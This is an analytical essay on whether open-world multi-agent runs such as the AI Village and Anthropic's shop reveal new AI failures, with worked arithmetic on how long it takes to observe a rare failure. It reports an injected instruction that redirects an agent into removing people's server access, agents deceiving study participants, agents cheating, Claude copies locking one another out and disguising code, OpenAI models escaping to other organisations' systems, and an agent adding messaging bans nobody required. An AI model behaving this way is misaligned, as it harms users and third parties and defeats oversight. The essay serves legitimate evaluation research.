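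Under Microsoft's 2025 scheme, the incident combines two existing failures. The 2026 revision added goal hijacking, in which an attacker's instructions look like part of a legitimate task but redirect the agent to another goal. This describes the holidays quite well. MAST has no category that fits well, because its failure modes concern agents that fail to work together, and in this incident an outsider rewrote an agent's rules.

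The facts of the case are clearer than how to classify it. A model obeyed text that it should not have trusted, which is an old weakness. The link in Ash's memory let the researcher exploit that weakness repeatedly, and because Ash controlled the server, real people lost access. The published logs date both the proposal and the removals to 11 February, so the attack did not need a two-week run. To find out how much the agent's setting contributed, one could show the bare model the same document in a chat, ask what it would do, and compare its refusal rate with Ash's, which was about half.

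## What the answer implies for the value of open-world discovery

A sceptic who accepts the familiar-weakness reading could argue that open-world runs are a poor way to discover failures:

1. As a method of discovery, open-world runs are worth their cost only if they reveal unknown categories of failure.
2. The failures in these runs reduce to known model weaknesses.
3. The runs therefore discover little.

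The second premise is mostly right about causes, although invented narratives seem to combine known causes in a new way. But the argument would fail even if every failure had a familiar cause, because a developer needs to know much more about a failure than its category.

### What a known category leaves open

A developer who knows that a model tends to give in to requests still has to find out which requests it gives in to, how often, how much harm this does and which other faults make the problem worse.

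The trigger can be hard to guess. In the shop's second phase, an engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Anthropic already knew from the first phase that the agent was too eager to please, but probably no one would have thought to write a test about onion futures.

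Another case comes from the journalist Evan Ratliff, who set up a technology company staffed by agents in the summer of 2025. According to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, he once asked them about their weekend. One claimed to have gone hiking, and several others added their own hiking stories. After Ratliff logged off, they went on planning a company outing until they had used up the $30 of credit he had bought. People already knew that chatbots invent human experiences, but the run showed that a polite question could set off a conversation that the agents did not end on their own.

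A run can also suggest a more specific cause than the category does. Binksmith's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* describes a week in 2025 when seven Village agents had to complete as many games as possible. o3 spent nearly all of it searching for an "environment matrix" spreadsheet that probably didn't exist. It had added the new goal to its notes but left its old to-do items there, and it kept treating them as current. If that is right, outdated notes, and not just habit, explain at least some of the weeks o3 spent on spreadsheets.

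It is just as hard to predict a failure's severity from its category. Tekofsky says the Village's failures were foreseeable, but that the agents' generality, autonomy and opacity made their severity and form unpredictable. When the agents recruited people for an experiment, for example, the team had to stop them from misleading participants about payment and approval by an ethics board. Both were ordinary false statements, but they could have done more harm than a wrong answer in a chat. Tekofsky concedes more to the sceptic than her evidence supports when she calls the failures foreseeable, since she did so afterwards and cites no predictions from before the runs.

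### Whether controlled tests could do the same for less

The sceptic can reply that controlled tests measure triggers, rates and severity with fewer resources, and there is good evidence for this. Fortune (2025) reports that a team at Google ran 180 controlled experiments to find out when several agents work better than one, which nobody could have learned from Ratliff's company alone. The team found that groups often do worse than a single agent, according to Science News, and that the outcome depends on whether a task divides into independent parts.

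Records of bounded tasks can also be informative. Characterising a failure usually means naming a symptom, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the first mistake. The median first mistake came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

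Agents also behave unexpectedly in closed settings. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a group of DeepMind's mathematics agents that worked on formal conjectures and could exchange messages and share solutions. Some agents began cheating without outside prompting, and others later challenged it. *ReLiveGym* (2026) replays weeks of real events to agents with continuing duties, such as sending a daily digest. One agent running on Claude Haiku worked normally for a week and then slept for three weeks. A developer could therefore find some failures that appear late in a run without deploying an agent among real people.

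However, someone has to decide which conditions to test. Suppose a developer lists 20 that might matter, such as persistent notes, a group chat, a false statement in the prompt or a customer who haggles. Those 20 conditions form 1,140 sets of three, and running 30 one-hour episodes for each set would take 34,200 hours.

A good experimental design would need far fewer episodes, because one episode can cover many sets of conditions at once. At the extreme, it becomes a long simulation with every condition switched on, much like Vending-Bench. But the simulation still contains only what its designers thought of, and neither a designer nor a recording is likely to provide a customer who wants onion futures. Anthropic gives this limit as part of its reason for opening a real shop, writing that simulations "only get you so far".

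Existing controlled data are also scarce for long runs, where they matter most. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* points out that earlier research mostly analysed short and medium-length tasks, leaving long-horizon failures poorly characterised. Its own longest runs reached about 200 steps, which would take a little over an hour at Gemini 2.5 Pro's pace in the Village.

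Automatic labelling will make large collections of runs easier to study, but it may hide the combinations of conditions that cause failures. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), a language model reads the record of a long session and names the single failure mode most responsible for the bad outcome. The label is meant to describe observable behavior, such as modifying the wrong file, not a supposed state of mind. Such labels could reveal new symptoms, but one label per session can't show that a failure needed three conditions at once.

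### How long it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose a failure occurs at random, on average once per 1,000 agent-hours. The chance of at least one occurrence in H hours is

P(H) = 1 − e^(−H/1000)

A 95% chance of seeing the failure requires H to be 1,000 × ln(20), or about 3,000 hours. Knowing the failure's category doesn't reduce that time, because it doesn't make the failure more frequent.

A single agent would take a long time to accumulate 3,000 hours. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 2,038 active hours, would have had only an 87% chance of showing the failure. Binksmith reports in *How the AI Village works* that the Village runs over 15 agents for 20 hours a week and spends roughly $10,000 a month on computing and infrastructure. But fifteen agents on that schedule would accumulate 3,000 hours in ten weeks, at a cost of about $23,000, excluding salaries.

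That estimate is optimistic for three reasons:

- It assumes that all 15 agents are equally prone to the failure. If only one of them is, the wait is 150 weeks.
- Agents in a group influence one another. The contact list misled several agents at once, but it was one event and not several independent ones.
- Somebody has to notice the failure. If reviewers miss half of all occurrences, they need about 6,000 hours for a 95% chance of spotting one. Binksmith acknowledges that there is a great deal in the Village's data that the team does not notice.

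It is also hard to estimate a failure's rate from one sighting. If the failure occurs exactly once in 3,000 hours, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from once in about 540 hours to once in about 118,000 hours.

A failure is much easier to reproduce once its trigger is known. If a researcher can recreate the conditions in a one-hour episode, and the failure then occurs in one episode out of ten, 29 episodes give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This test takes far fewer resources than the original run, as the sceptic says, but without that run the researcher might not have known which conditions to recreate.

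### Why new categories would not make the runs indispensable

The opposite conclusion, that only open-world runs can find these failures, doesn't follow from the distinctive reading either. One run can prove that a failure is possible, but establishing a category takes several cases with something in common, and one copy of a model with one memory can't supply them.

Simulations can also reveal failures before open-world runs do. Vending-Bench's agents had given up on workable businesses and reported imaginary crimes before Claudius opened its shop. Anthropic compares the all-night conversations about transcendence to the "spiritual bliss attractor state" it had already described in its system card for Claude 4, a document about the model's testing and behavior. The shop showed that something similar could happen to two agents with a business to run.

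What an open-world run adds, and what researchers should do next, depends on the sense in which a failure is new.

| Sense of "new" | What an open-world run adds | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| New symptom | An example of the failure with real tools and real people | Give the bare model the same material in a chat and see whether it makes the same mistake |
| New cause | A reason to suspect a process that short tests miss | Restart the agent many times, with and without its accumulated notes |
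| New combination | A list of conditions that were present together | Remove one condition at a time and repeat each version |
| New rate or severity | Evidence of actual harm, and a rough rate if the run is long enough | Count failures in repeated runs, and limit the agent's permissions in the meantime |

### Field observations that became controlled tests

The best example from 2026 is a test of conflicting instructions. Anthropic says a behavior it had seen in real-world deployment inspired the test, but does not describe that behavior. In each episode, three copies of one Claude model had to translate the same software from Python, each into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched them for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

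All the models quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes, whereas most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Some of the Mythos truces came only after one agent had locked the others out.

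The deployment had shown only that such a conflict was possible, while the test measured how often each model escalates and how often it makes peace. The test ran 120 episodes per model, each with three agents for up to four hours. Even at up to 1,440 agent-hours per model, that is about half of what it takes to have a good chance of seeing a once-in-1,000-hours failure a single time.

The Village's gaming goal led to a more modest test. In the original week, agents announced in the group chat which games were going well, and others copied them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, tried several games before it followed Claude Opus 4 to the puzzle game 2048 and narrowly beat its best score. Tekofsky writes that the copying gave some agents higher scores than they would have earned alone, which undermined the competition. When the team reran the goal without the shared chat, the agents stuck with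 whichever game they had tried first.

This supports the view that the chat caused the copying, because the rerun removed the suspected cause. But Tekofsky doesn't report the number of reruns or their scores. The chat can't have been the only influence, since GPT-5 spent the whole original week on Minesweeper even though it could read about the others' games.

The team also compared scaffolds by adding a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that ran in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Binksmith writes that over four months the team noticed no major difference in competence between the two copies. This makes it less likely that the Village's own scaffold holds its agents back, although the evidence is the team's impression of two agents and doesn't cover every kind of failure.

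Simply repeating a goal is much less useful. The Village's agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025 but only $510 in 2026, when the models were more capable. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky attributes the decline mainly to a drop in human interest. People could no longer join the chat, and an AI fundraiser was less of a novelty. Because the models, the chat and the public's interest all changed, the totals can't show how any one change affected the agents.

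### Whether the Village could have predicted a real incident

If open-world runs are good at discovery, their findings should help people anticipate failures elsewhere. A serious incident in July 2026 offers a partial test of this. OpenAI reports that during cybersecurity evaluations, its models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and reached other organisations' systems. One of these organisations was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

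*AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* argues that much of the incident was predictable from the Village. The post compares 14 features of the incident with the team's own observations and finds many matches, including agents that appoint themselves leaders, form teams with their own goals, leave notes for one another and accept instructions without good reason.

The post includes the caveat that hindsight makes such matches easy to find. Some of the features would also fit almost any large group of agents, and none indicates that agents would break into another company's systems. A written forecast from before July would have been much stronger evidence.

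The Village team had not seen some of the failures of OpenAI's agents, and these mismatches are at least as instructive as the matches. Some of OpenAI's agents set aside their assigned goals for the good of the group, but the team had not seen this in the Village. OpenAI's agents had also mostly received impossible tasks, which the post treats as a driver of their misconduct. The Village team had set practically impossible goals too, such as reducing global poverty, but had not seen its agents turn to desperate strategies. The post suggests that this is because nobody rewards or selects the Village's agents for success. If so, an open-world run, however long, can miss failures that depend on how developers train and reward a model.

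### What developers changed

The clearest practical result of the open-world runs is a set of new rules and tools, most of which don't depend on whether the failures are new. Anthropic changed the shop's inventory system so that Claudius could always see what it had paid for an item, and gave Claudius a way to collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also assigned custom merchandise to a separate agent, which worked better than adding a chief executive. The shop's results improved, but Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to the changes.

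After the false outreach emails and thank-you notes that some recipients regarded as spam, the Village team first told its agents not to send unsolicited messages. The team now approves messages to strangers, but only those that offer the recipient substantial value, because it found that agents often overestimated or ignored this value. Gemini agents get extra instructions to look up an element's exact position before clicking it and to take only one action per response.

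Other organisations can use these findings too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying agents, uses the 93-person contact list to argue for marking which documents someone has verified and telling agents to give those more weight. It notes that the false belief spread even though the Village already mixed models from different companies. Removing o3 was a remedy, but it came after the damage was done.

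Long runs can also show that a fix has stopped working. In 2025, the Village team told Gemini 2.5 Pro to assume by default that a problem was its own mistake. Binksmith reports that its performance improved while this instruction was at the top of its notes. Over many rewrites of the notes, the instruction lost its meaning, and the agent went back to seeing bugs everywhere. In a test that ended before those rewrites, the fix would have looked successful. Now that the team knows what went wrong, a short test with repeated rewrites could catch this failure.

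Agents may also apply a restriction too broadly. By the summer of 2026, the Village's GPT-5.6 agents were limiting their outreach more than their prompts required. One of them, Luna, filled its memory with rules against messaging anyone, even though it had been assigned to reach out to other AI agents. The team does not say whether its earlier warnings about unsolicited messages contributed to this.
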